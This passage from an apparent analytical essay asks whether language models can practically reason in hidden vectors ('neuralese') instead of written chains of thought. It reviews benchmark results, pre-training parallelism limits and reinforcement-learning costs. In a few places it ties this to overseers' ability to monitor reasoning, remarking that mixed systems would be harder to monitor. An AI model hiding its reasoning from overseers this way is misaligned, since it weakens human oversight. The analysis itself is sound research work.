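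Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzle, with a vocabulary of only 40 tokens, gave a different result. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its vectors and 13.8% without them, and the vectors seemed to hold several candidate steps at once. So parallel search in vectors is possible. Ordinary models seem not to do it because they have already learned a different way of working, and because their additional layers make it less necessary.

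Tests on larger models point to the same conclusion. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions using the reasoning from other questions. Swapping written reasoning in this way cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. With Coconut vectors, its accuracy was 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after. In the other three models, swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy by 38 to 50 points, while swapping Coconut vectors changed it by between −3.4 and +0.9 points.

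This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a written argument for the wrong answer is misleading, while a meaningless vector is easy to ignore. The models had also learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles but were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that often doesn't require step-by-step reasoning. Still, if the vectors had contained much of the reasoning, swapping them should have lowered the score by more than three points. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) makes a similar case for chess, where the benefit seems to come from how training changes the model's weights, not from using the vectors as a scratchpad.

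*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite view, reporting that slightly changing the direction of latent vectors, but not their length, consistently improves accuracy in models of up to 8 billion parameters. That would be impossible if the models ignored the vectors. The two findings can both be true, since the methods and tasks differ and Coconut's own GSM8K result already showed that the vectors contributed somewhat on mathematics. But a high score from a latent method is not evidence of latent reasoning without a control such as the pause tokens, and many published comparisons are only with text and other latent methods.

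### Better methods, harder problems

Later methods have closed much of the gap with written reasoning on school mathematics. CODI, one of the most widely used, trains the same model as both a teacher that reads the written steps and a student that has only a few vectors. Training makes the student's internal state just before the answer more like the teacher's. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that CODI reaches 94% of the accuracy of written reasoning at twice the speed. The paper's own method, which starts from noise and refines the vectors in a few rounds, reaches 97% at 3.9 times the speed. These experiments used models of up to 3 billion parameters.

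A few papers claim that reasoning in vectors beats reasoning in words. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that it scored an average of 4 points higher in GPT-2, with fewer than half the output tokens. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports better results than text, but its headline gain of 9.5% is over other latent methods.

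However, the standard training set for this work is unusually easy to compress. It is a version of GSM8K with about 385,000 problems, each solved by a short string of equations with no words. Yerram, He and Choi (2026) found in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* that more than half of the problems reduce to 100 structures, so a model can do well on these by learning the common patterns.

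They then made the reasoning more realistic in stages. When the solutions were bare equations about 25 tokens long, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters got 61.9% with text and 53.0% with CODI. When the solutions were in sentences, it got 53.7% and 47.8%. Finally, they used harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with solutions hundreds of tokens long that the model had written itself. Text got 23.8%, and CODI's best score was 9.9%. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got 52.8% with text and 14.5% with CODI.

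CODI did worse with 20 vectors than with 10 in both models, even though a longer chain ought to help on problems whose solutions take several hundred tokens. This weakens the objection that ten vectors are too few for such problems. Coconut showed the same ceiling.

Yerram and colleagues also tested their own method, which predicts a few tokens at a time and merges them into one vector. Because the method keeps a link to words, they could see where it went wrong. The sentences were mostly fine, but the model dropped signs, lost digits and produced malformed equations, and then could not recover. Merging more tokens into each vector did little harm on common-sense questions. We would expect this from the error-correction argument, since an explanation in words can tolerate imprecision that would ruin an equation. The experiments covered only two small models, so they don't show that larger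 ones would fail the same way.

### Larger models

The bandwidth argument implies that latent feedback should become more useful as models grow. For the basic version, the opposite has happened. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, trained three sizes of Llama on GSM8K and averaged the results of four mathematics tests:

| Method | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
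| Written chain of thought | 29.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |
| Coconut | 25.2% | 50.3% | 41.5% |
| Latent Thoughts Tuning | 36.4% | 52.4% | 70.3% |

Coconut matched reasoning in text at 3 billion parameters but fell 20 points behind it at 8 billion. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) also found that Coconut stopped improving at that size, but did not find that its performance collapsed.

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the two ends of the stack. The first layer has learned to read token embeddings, and the top-layer vector is a different kind of object. The two smaller Llama models use the same table of vectors for input and output, which keeps the two kinds fairly similar. The 8-billion model has separate tables. Their remedy is to blend the internal vector $h$ with a Soft Thinking average $e_{\text{pred}}$, which the first layer can read:

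$$e_{\text{fusion}} = \alpha\, h + (1 - \alpha)\, e_{\text{pred}}$$

Without the blend, accuracy dropped by 23.5 points at 8 billion parameters but by only 8 points at 3 billion. The drop therefore looks like an engineering fault that researchers can fix. With the blend, the 8-billion-parameter model beat text reasoning by 8.6 points, one of the clearest gains in this literature.

Three details make the result less impressive. The model still writes most of its reasoning as text and inserts a vector only where it is unsure of the next word. The text baseline is also weak, scoring 49.5% on GSM8K, whereas the 1-billion model that Yerram and colleagues trained on far more examples reached 61.9% with text. A method that helps a poorly trained model may add little to a good one. Finally, plain Soft Thinking achieved about half of the gain, scoring 66.0%.

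On harder problems, models of a similar size trained on worked examples still score lower when they reason in vectors than when they reason in text. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) compares the two in Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science questions. Text averaged 29.9% and vectors 27.0%, though vectors needed only about a quarter as many steps. After reinforcement learning, vectors averaged 41.7% and text 37.5%. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar lead for vectors. Its vectors are mixtures of token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking, so they stay closer to words than Coconut's do.

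Agents can also pass vectors to each other, as in the scenario's shared memory. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested four copies of a 2-billion-parameter model that shared their internal states instead of written messages. Accuracy was 0 to 13 points higher than with text, but each test had only 100 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The main benefit was again speed, because the agents didn't have to write and read messages.

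### The largest gain over text so far

In *LaTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the largest models in this group of experiments. In their method, the model first explores a problem in vectors, then works out and checks the answer in an ordinary written chain of thought. They chose this split because earlier methods that used only vectors had done badly on problems that need exact symbolic work.

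The first version needs no training. A fixed matrix converts each top-layer vector into a form the first layer can take as input, and the model switches to text when its next-word prediction becomes very uncertain or when the vector resembles a signal to stop. Qwen3-14B improved from 70.0% to 73.3% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and used about a third fewer steps. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, it rose from 93.4% to 97.2%. Its scores on a science test and a programming test each fell by about 2 points.

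When Li and colleagues fixed the number of vectors in the latent phase in advance, accuracy was highest at 50 to 60 vectors and fell with more. Even the best score, 63.3%, was below that of text. In this 40-layer model, 50 passes come to about 10,000 serial operations at five per layer, which is Arike's limit for neuralese. The written reasoning that followed the latent phase was still around 10,000 tokens long, so an overseer would have had a lot to read.

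After being trained to use a latent phase, Qwen3-14B reached 80.0% on AIME 2025, 10 points above the ordinary model. The test has 30 problems, so that is three more correct answers. Without this training, the gain was one. The training material came from a stronger model, which had condensed each solution into a short plan and a shorter derivation. The ordinary Qwen3-14B was not trained on this material, so some of the 10 points may come from better training material rather than from vectors.

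The accuracy gain disappears at 32 billion parameters. The untrained method left OLMo3-32B-Think's scores unchanged on AIME 2025 and one programming test, raised two others and lowered three. OLMo lost 4.0 points on MATH-500, where Qwen3-14B had gained 3.8. Its average accuracy over all seven tests fell from 82.9% to 82.2%. The model still took fewer steps on most of the tests, including 22% fewer on AIME 2025. Li and colleagues trained only the 14-billion-parameter model, so a trained version at 32 billion might do better.

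These are the main comparisons with text, from the smallest model to the largest. The rows for GPT-2 and the models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters show averages over several tests.

| Model | Test | Text | With vectors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | School mathematics | – | 4 points higher | *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* |
| Llama, 1 billion | MATH | 23.8% | 9.9% | Yerram and colleagues |
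| Qwen, 1.5 billion | MATH | 52.8% | 14.5% | Yerram and colleagues |
| Qwen, 7 billion, worked examples only | Competition mathematics and science | 29.9% | 27.0% | *Selective Latent Thinking* |
| Llama, 8 billion | School mathematics | 61.7% | 70.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen, 14 billion, trained | AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 80.0% | Li and colleagues |
| OLMo, 32 billion, untrained | Seven tests | 82.9% | 82.2% | Li and colleagues |

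The two largest gains come from systems that mix vectors with a written chain of thought, whereas *AI 2027* forecasts a model that no longer needs the text. A mixed system could be worth building for its speed alone, though it would be somewhat harder to monitor. So far, these systems still do most of their reasoning on hard problems in text.

Published research is also an imperfect guide to what companies know. A developer that had found a large gain in a frontier model would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret, and university groups can rarely afford to train anything bigger than the models in the table. The largest model in the open literature for which latent feedback has beaten text on accuracy appears to have 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B, an ordinary text model from the same family, has about 17 times as many.

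## Why latent reasoning is costly in pre-training

Most of these experiments added latent feedback to models that had already learned to reason in text. If developers built it in from the start, a model could learn to use its vectors while reading trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so the lack of vector reasoning to imitate would matter less. But pre-training is affordable only because the computer can process a whole text at once, and latent feedback makes that harder.

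### Why ordinary training runs in parallel

A text of 4,096 tokens gives a model about 4,096 predictions to learn from. The computer has the whole text in advance, and each layer needs only the output of the layer below at the same and earlier positions. The computer can therefore run the first layer at all positions at once, then the second layer, and so on. The attention mechanism hides later tokens from each position, so the model can't copy the token it is supposed to predict.

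Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that this works because of the same restriction that limits serial depth. The restriction doesn't help when a model writes new text, because the model has to generate one token at a time anyway.

With latent feedback at every token, the first layer at position 2 has to wait for the top-layer vector from position 1. For a model with 100 layers, the difference is large:

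| One text of 4,096 tokens | Ordinary training | Latent feedback at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Layer steps that must follow one another | 100 | 409,600 |
| Vectors that the computer processes in each step | 4,096 | 1 |
| Vectors processed in total | 409,600 | 409,600 |

Training with feedback requires the same total arithmetic as ordinary training but takes far longer. A chip has to fetch a layer's parameters from memory before it can use them. In ordinary training, it fetches them once and applies them to thousands of vectors. With feedback, it has to fetch them again for every token, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

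Developers can reduce the waste by training on many texts in parallel. A batch of 4,096 texts of this length contains about 16.8 million tokens. With feedback, each step processes only 4,096 vectors, one from each text. That might keep a handful of chips busy, but frontier developers train on tens of thousands. In ordinary training, those chips would process all 16.8 million vectors in each step. To match that with feedback, a developer would need 4,096 times as many texts in each batch.

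### The latency limit

Very large batches are a poor solution because a model learns through a series of updates to its parameters. Each update uses the average of the gradients computed from the examples in the batch. More examples make that average more reliable, but beyond the critical batch size, extra examples add little. A training run therefore needs a minimum number of sequential updates, and each takes at least as long as a forward and backward pass through the layers.

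Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts this limit, the "latency wall", at $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for ordinary language models. The time it takes to move data between and within chips would start to hold back training much earlier, at $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. The underlying paper, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, gives about half these figures, for a three-month run. When it appeared in November 2024, the lower limit was about a hundred times the size of the largest training run, and the paper projected that developers would reach it in about three years.

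Ordinary models are far from the wall, but latent feedback would bring them much closer to it. Suppose each layer step takes at least 20 microseconds, no matter how little it computes. An ordinary 100-layer model then needs at least 4 milliseconds per update, so almost 2 billion updates could fit in 90 days. With feedback at each of 4,096 tokens, an update takes at least 16 seconds, and only about 475,000 could fit. With texts of 32,768 tokens, the number falls to about 59,000.

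At 16.8 million tokens per update, 475,000 updates would still cover 8 trillion tokens. So on short texts, latency alone doesn't rule out exact feedback, and the idle chips are the more serious problem. But *Data movement limits to frontier model training* suggests two solutions to the latency wall, larger batches and "wider and shallower" models, and latent feedback works against the second by making the computation deeper.

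### Unstable gradients

Long chains also make it harder for a model to learn. To update a parameter $\theta$, the computer has to work out how a small change in it would affect each prediction. With feedback, the parameter influences a prediction through every earlier vector as well. Wang and colleagues break the effect on the vector $h_t$ down into a sum over positions:

$$\frac{d h_t}{d\theta} = \sum_{s=1}^{t} J_t\, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{s+1}\; g_s$$

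Here $g_s$ is the direct effect of $\theta$ at position $s$, and $J_j$ describes how the vector at position $j$ depends on the one before it. The long product of the $J_j$ factors causes the trouble. If each step enlarges a change by 1%, the change grows by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{17}$ over 4,095 steps, and the updates are far too large. If each step shrinks it by 1%, almost nothing is left, and the model can't learn from much earlier positions. Bengio and colleagues described this problem in recurrent networks in 1994, and it is one reason those networks were hard to train on long texts.

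The chain can also become unstable when the model runs. Wang and colleagues trained a model to use feedback over a single token step, and its vectors diverged when the feedback ran for longer. Training on two steps in 3% of the batches fixed this, and the feedback then stayed stable through 1,000 rounds. They also kept the vectors at a constant scale and added a little noise in training. They don't know exactly why the vectors settle so quickly, and some training schedules that used less compute still failed.

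### Recurrences that a computer can solve in parallel

Researchers have several ways to avoid going through a text one token at a time. The oldest is to make the recurrence linear, so that each state is a matrix times the previous state plus something that depends on the current input:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

Two such steps in a row equal one step of the same form, with the matrix $A_t A_{t-1}$. The computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on, processing 4,096 tokens in 12 rounds. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Mamba2, a well-known model of this type, and it predicted text somewhat better than a transformer of the same size.

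However, a linear recurrence isn't latent feedback, because each layer passes a state to itself at the next position and nothing goes from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The states are also limited in what they can track. A single Mamba2 layer got 51% on the parity puzzle, which is no better than guessing.

Danieli and colleagues attribute this to linearity, which seems too broad an explanation. A linear recurrence could solve parity by multiplying a stored number by −1 at every 1 in the string, but Mamba2 only allows positive multipliers. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) also shows that a linear recurrence can track five objects through a long series of shuffles, but this requires full matrices, which take much more computation to multiply.

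Danieli and colleagues' own method handles nonlinear recurrences by applying Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations, to a whole text at once. It starts with a guess for all the states, replaces the recurrence with a linear approximation around that guess, solves the approximation in parallel and repeats. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tested, and the method was up to 665 times faster than computing the states one by one. They used it to train language models with 7 billion parameters. In a separate test, single layers of the same kind solved parity perfectly. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to such methods, notes that the usual limitations of Newton's method kept the first versions from being widely used.

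The speed-up depends on a simplification by Danieli and colleagues, who let each number in the state depend only on its own previous value and left it to later layers to mix the numbers. Without this, the linear approximation needs a matrix at every token that describes how each number in the state depends on each number in the previous one. For a vector of 5,120 numbers, as in Qwen3-14B, that is 26 million entries per token and about 107 billion for a text of 4,096 tokens. The simplification works for a small recurrent unit inside a layer, but in latent feedback the recurrence runs through the whole model, where every number can affect every other, so the method can't be transferred directly.

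### Repeated passes over the text

For latent feedback itself, most researchers use a cruder approximation. The computer first runs an ordinary pass without feedback, which gives a provisional top-layer vector at every position. It then runs the model again at all positions together, and each position receives the provisional vector from the one before. Leaving out attention, pass $k$ computes

$$h_t^{(k)} = F\big(e_t,\, h_{t-1}^{(k-1)}\big)$$

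where $e_t$ is the token's embedding and $F$ is the whole stack of layers. In a 100-layer model, two passes take 200 layer steps instead of 409,600. In exchange, the feedback reaches only one token further with each extra pass. Exact feedback across the whole text would take 4,096 passes, which is no quicker than going token by token and needs thousands of times as much arithmetic.

Extra passes require more computing power, so Wang and colleagues used them only in the last quarter of pre-training. Their 1-billion-parameter model still writes a token at every step, but also takes the vector as input. After instruction tuning, the version trained on 400 billion tokens with 1.5 times the usual computing power scored 73.1% on GSM8K. An ordinary model scored 68.4% after the same number of tokens and 70.1% after a trillion. On HumanEval, a programming test, the ordinary trillion-token model scored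 slightly higher than theirs.

In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let every layer read the results of deeper layers at the previous position. This raised their largest model's average score on 17 tests from 45.1% to 47.0%, but training took 25% more computing power.

These comparisons hold model size fixed, but a developer could also use the extra computing power to train a larger model. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options for models with 60 to 778 million parameters. In its fitted formula, latent feedback improves text prediction as much as adding 10 to 19% more parameters would, but it requires 20 to 27% more computing power per token. A larger ordinary model would therefore predict text slightly better with the same training compute. Xiong and colleagues found that a larger ordinary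 model would do about equally well.

But the model with feedback needs less computing power to run because it stays smaller. It also learns more from limited data. Huang and colleagues found that feedback saved up to 48% of the computing power compared with an ordinary model of the same size that trained for longer on the same text.

Wang and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that repeated passes lead to neuralese. After three passes, more passes hardly changed the vectors. They also took four written solutions to mathematics problems, averaging about 420 tokens, and recomputed the model's internal states with three parallel passes. The model's most likely next token was the same as in step-by-step generation at 99.88% of positions. If three passes reproduce nearly all of the model's top predictions, the model can't be relying much on hidden chains hundreds of steps long. For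 a 100-layer model, three passes come to 1,500 serial operations at five per layer, well below Arike's limit of 10,000.

The approximation helps much less when every state really depends on the whole history. In the shuffling task, *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* found that this kind of repeated pass needed nearly as many rounds as there were shuffles.

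### Vectors from a teacher, or at a few positions

Another way to restore parallel training is to prepare the vectors in advance. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) run an already trained model, the teacher, over the training text and record a vector of its probabilities for the next token at every position. The new model receives these vectors as feedback and learns to predict the next ones. When it generates text, it feeds back its own predictions instead. It matched or outperformed ordinary models trained with the same computing power.

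Tirosh and colleagues tested this method on the shuffling task, training two-layer models on series of up to 16 shuffles. An ordinary transformer failed at 12 shuffles, but a model trained on that transformer's outputs solved all series of 12. It solved half of those with 16 and failed on longer ones, so it hadn't learned a procedure that works at any length. A model with a recurrent teacher solved 96% of series with 32 shuffles. But Tirosh and colleagues had to train that teacher one step at a time, so the method only moved the sequential training to a different model.

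Developers can also limit feedback to a few positions, as Coconut does when it replaces written steps with vectors. Six latent steps in a 100-layer model add 600 layer steps to the 100 that the text requires, a small fraction of the 409,600 needed with feedback at every position. But the rest of the text gets no feedback, and developers have to choose where to put the vectors. The choice is easy in a worked solution with marked steps but much less obvious in ordinary web text.

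### Adding feedback after pre-training

Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, avoided the cost of pre-training with feedback by giving each token in a finished 4.2-billion-parameter model a second residual stream, whose final state carries over to the next token. The layers ignore this stream at first, so the model initially behaves exactly as before and gradually learns to use the stream.

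After 5 billion more tokens of training, the model with feedback scored 7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 13 points higher on AIME 2025 than an ordinary model trained on the same data. Fine-tuning it with six passes took about 2.9 times as much compute per token, but it also did better on competition mathematics when both models used the same amount of fine-tuning compute. A version trained with only two passes seemed to do well in training but did no better than the ordinary model when generating text.

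Cai and colleagues also tested whether the model could reason without writing out the steps. They trained it on solutions in which meaningless filler tokens replaced part of the reasoning. It then scored 21% on GSM8K when it answered immediately and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. An ordinary model gained nothing from the filler, and the first model's gain disappeared when they set the carried vector to zero. This is better evidence of latent reasoning than most papers offer, because many lack such a control. But 40% is still far below the more than 90% that the ordinary model gets when it writes out its reasoning.

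Reinforcement learning has a parallelism problem too. The model writes its attempts token by token, but the training program normally processes each finished attempt in parallel. When Cai and colleagues approximated the feedback with three passes at this stage, accuracy rose for 100 steps and then fell from 76% to 13% within the next 50. Training was stable when they instead reused the vectors saved from the original attempt. Those vectors are exact only if the model hasn't changed since it made the attempt, which is a drawback for developers who save time by letting writing and training overlap.

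The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Largest model | Speed or cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear recurrence (Mamba2) | 7 billion parameters | 12 rounds for 4,096 tokens | Nonlinear steps between states, and any path from top to bottom |
| Newton's method (Danieli and colleagues) | 7 billion | Up to 665 times faster than one state at a time | Mixing of numbers within the recurrence |
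| Repeated passes in pre-training (Wang and colleagues) | 1 billion | 1.28 to 1.5 times the computing power | Training on feedback over more than a few tokens |
| Repeated passes in pre-training (Xiong and colleagues) | 4 billion, of which 162 million are active per token | 1.25 times the computing power | The same |
| Repeated passes in fine-tuning (Cai and colleagues) | 4.2 billion | 2.9 times the cost per token | The same |
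| Vectors from a teacher (Tirosh and colleagues) | 1 billion | Fully parallel, plus the cost of running the teacher | Unlimited depth, unless the teacher is recurrent |
| A few latent steps (Coconut) | 8 billion | 700 layer steps with six vectors and 100 layers | Feedback in the rest of the text |

### Which costs will remain

If each of 1,000 hidden steps depends on the finished result of the one before, the computer has to run them in order, however many chips it has. Faster chips shorten each step, but they speed up ordinary models as well. The methods above are fast because they restrict the recurrence or cut it short, so they work best for models that don't need long hidden chains.

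Unstable gradients and the extra computing power needed for short-range feedback are more of an engineering problem. Researchers can already control the gradients over short distances. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that training inefficiency was holding companies back in 2025. For feedback over a few tokens, the extra computing power needed has since fallen to roughly 20 to 50%, at least in small models. That partly fulfils the second premise of their forecast, although a larger ordinary model may still be a better use of the money.

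Running the long hidden chains in *AI 2027* on every token of pre-training remains impractical. A developer who wanted them would probably pre-train an ordinary model and add the feedback afterwards. The compute needed for latent pre-training would then matter much less than whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can teach a model to use long chains well, which nobody has yet shown in a large model.

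## How the split between pre-training and post-training compute moves the date

A developer who adds latent feedback only after ordinary pre-training avoids most of the slowdown from computing vectors one token at a time. Feedback should slow reinforcement learning very little, since the model already writes its attempts token by token. The possible gain then depends on post-training's share of the developer's computing power. More efficient reasoning at this stage would save almost nothing if the share is 1%, but could save a lot if it is half. This is why Kokotajlo and colleagues cited the growing share of post-training as a reason to expect a better tradeoff by April 2027.

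### A simple cost model

A small calculation shows how far this argument goes. It is an illustration with made-up inputs and does not come from the literature.

Set the cost of training an ordinary text model to 1. A share $s$ of this goes to post-training and the rest to pre-training. Now suppose that a model with latent feedback could reach the same ability, but that its pre-training costs $k$ times as much and its post-training $r$ times as much. Its total cost is

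$$k(1-s) + rs$$

The two models cost the same when

$$s = \frac{k-1}{k-r}$$

Above that share, the model with feedback is cheaper. If vectors halve the cost of post-training ($r = 0.5$), the break-even shares are:

| Pre-training penalty $k$ | Post-training share needed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% |

Exact feedback at every token belongs near the bottom of this table, because the penalty on a large cluster of chips could run into the thousands. No plausible growth in post-training would make up for that. The approximations that use a few repeated passes belong near the top, with penalties of roughly 1.2 to 1.5. But they only pass vectors over short distances, so it seems optimistic to expect them to halve the compute needed for post-training. If they reduced it by only 10%, the required shares would rise to 67% and 83%, and if they didn't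 reduce it at all, no share would be large enough.

The calculation leaves out the cost of serving users. Including it favours feedback, because the model also writes token by token when people use it. Suppose a company spends as much on serving a model as on training it, and vectors halve this cost too. With half of the training budget in post-training, the company could then accept a pre-training penalty of 2.5 instead of 1.5, which is still far below the penalty for exact feedback.

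### Converting a finished model

The calculation changes if the developer pre-trains an ordinary model and then teaches it to use vectors. Pre-training costs the same as before, and the developer pays an extra amount $c$ for the conversion. This is worth doing if

$$(1-s) + c + rs < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < s(1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$ again, the two routes compare as follows:

| Post-training share | Highest affordable penalty if feedback starts in pre-training | Highest affordable cost of conversion |
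|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 times | 0.5% of the budget |
| 9% | 1.05 times | 4.5% |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 25% |
| 85% | 3.8 times | 42.5% |

Raising post-training's share of compute from 1% to 50% makes it worthwhile to convert a pre-trained model to neuralese even if conversion takes 50 times as much compute. The same increase barely helps a developer who wants long chains of feedback from the start of pre-training. The share therefore matters most if conversion works.

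Conversion might not take much compute. Cai and colleagues trained their finished model on another 5 billion tokens. For a model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would add about 0.15% to pre-training compute, even at 2.9 times the usual compute per token. By this estimate, conversion could have been worth the extra compute when post-training was only 1% of the total.

But the developer would have saved at most half a percent of its budget, which is hardly worth the risk of changing an architecture that works. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million. If half of that went to post-training and vectors halved the post-training cost, the developer would save up to $125 million per model. So post-training's share of compute mostly determines how much a developer stands to gain by trying vectors.

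The low estimate also applies only to the kind of feedback that Cai and colleagues taught a model with 4.2 billion parameters to use. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to teach a frontier model to reason through thousands of vectors, or whether current methods can do it.

### Why reinforcement learning isn't free of the penalty

The assumption that vectors halve the compute needed for post-training is optimistic. The model has to learn from its attempts as well as generate them, and the standard method for learning from them depends on tokens.

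That method is called a policy gradient. It raises the probability of the choices in successful attempts and lowers it for the choices in failed ones:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to token $w_t$ given the earlier tokens, and $A$ is the attempt's score minus the model's average score. If the model wrote the word "factorise" when its probability was 20% and then solved the problem, training raises that probability slightly.

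A latent vector has no such probability, because the model always computes the same vector from the same input. Training therefore has no alternative vectors to compare. Reinforcement learning needs that variety, since a common method is to have the model attempt each problem several times and compare the scores. Attempts written in tokens soon diverge because the software picks each token partly at random. With fixed vectors, every attempt at a problem would contain the same hidden reasoning, and only the written answers could differ.

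#### Adding noise

One solution is to add random noise to each vector. If the model computes $\mu_\theta$ and the software passes on $h = \mu_\theta + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random, then $h$ has a probability density:

$$\log \pi_\theta(h) = -\frac{\lVert h - \mu_\theta \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

Training can now move $\mu_\theta$ towards the noisy vectors that led to correct answers. The software can also save each noisy vector and treat it like a token the model has already written. Because the learning program then has every input in advance, it can process a finished attempt in parallel, as it does with text.

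The difficulty is the size of the vectors. Developers usually reuse a batch of attempts for several updates, and to keep this stable they limit how much the probability of any one choice can change, often to about 20%. Take a vector of 5,120 numbers, and suppose an update moves each number by just 5% of the noise's standard deviation. The log of the density then falls by an average of

$$\frac{5{,}120 \times 0.05^2}{2} = 6.4$$

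which means the same vector has become about 600 times less likely. A tiny change in every number breaks the limit many times over. Developers could make smaller updates, but training would take longer. They could add more noise, but the vector would then carry less information, and information is the main reason to use vectors at all.

Mixtures of token embeddings, which Latent-GRPO uses, are easier to handle because the tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so a method can sample them and track their probabilities. But the model's reasoning stays close to words.

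#### Learning through the whole chain

The alternative is to treat the vectors as extra layers of the network. Then only the written answer needs a probability, and training passes gradients back from the answer through every vector that led to it. This requires no noise, but the backward pass has to follow the chain one step at a time.

Suppose a 100-layer model takes 10,000 latent steps to solve a problem. Generating the attempt takes a million layer steps in sequence. Ordinary training could then learn from it in only 100 sequential steps forwards and 100 backwards, because it processes all positions together. Backpropagating through the latent chain takes another million sequential steps backwards. A backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward one, so learning might take twice as long as generation.

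That is much milder than the penalty in pre-training, but it could still cancel the gain. Suppose that for a text model, generation takes 70% of post-training time and learning takes 30%, and that vectors halve the number of steps. If learning still runs in parallel, both parts halve and the total falls to 50%. If learning takes twice as long as generation, the total is

$$0.35 + 0.70 = 1.05$$

and the model with feedback costs 5% more than the text model. The long chain also brings back the problem of unstable gradients. Developers can cut the chain and train only through its last few steps, but then the model gets no direct signal about whether its early reasoning was any good.

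#### What the experiments found

Cai and colleagues' training collapsed when they approximated the feedback but stayed stable when they reused saved vectors. Saved vectors let learning run in parallel, so a developer may keep most of the speed of ordinary reinforcement learning, as long as the vectors are up to date.

Reinforcement learning also seems to suit vectors well. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, it added 14.7 points when the model reasoned in vectors and 7.6 points when it reasoned in text. One would expect this difference if a model has no examples of vector reasoning to imitate and has to learn it by trial and error.

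These results make a large saving in post-training compute seem possible, but the models were small and their latent phases were shorter than frontier models' chains of thought. A method that halves the compute at this scale might save much less, or nothing, on tasks that take an agent hours.

### What developers have disclosed about the split

Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. Then new techniques for training reasoning models made it worthwhile to use far more of it for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and that with the new techniques developers could match earlier performance using about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

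Its example is a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer gets the same overall performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Post-training's share of the total rises from 1% to 9%, although spending on it hasn't changed.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It suggests that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and that post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too many experiments, so OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. OpenAI has not published the split between pre-training and post-training compute for either model.

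Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that developers couldn't keep increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, a rate from one estimate it cites, for much more than a year. If post-training starts at 1% of total training compute and pre-training stays constant, post-training's share rises to 9% after four months, 50% after eight and 91% after twelve. By then, total compute would be about 11 times its starting level, and another tenfold increase in post-training would multiply the total nearly tenfold.

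#### Where the share might settle

A developer that can choose freely will move computing power to whichever stage improves the model more. Suppose performance depends on the logarithms of pre-training compute $P$ and post-training compute $R$, with weights $a$ and $b$:

$$a \log P + b \log R$$

For a fixed total, this is highest when post-training gets a share of $b/(a+b)$. If tripling either stage helps equally, the best share is 50%, whatever the size of the budget. A share of 95% would be best only if tripling post-training helped 19 times as much as tripling pre-training. This model is crude, and real returns change with scale. But it suggests that the share would naturally settle near 50%, well below the 95% at which a tenfold penalty in pre-training becomes worthwhile.

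#### Grok 4 and Composer

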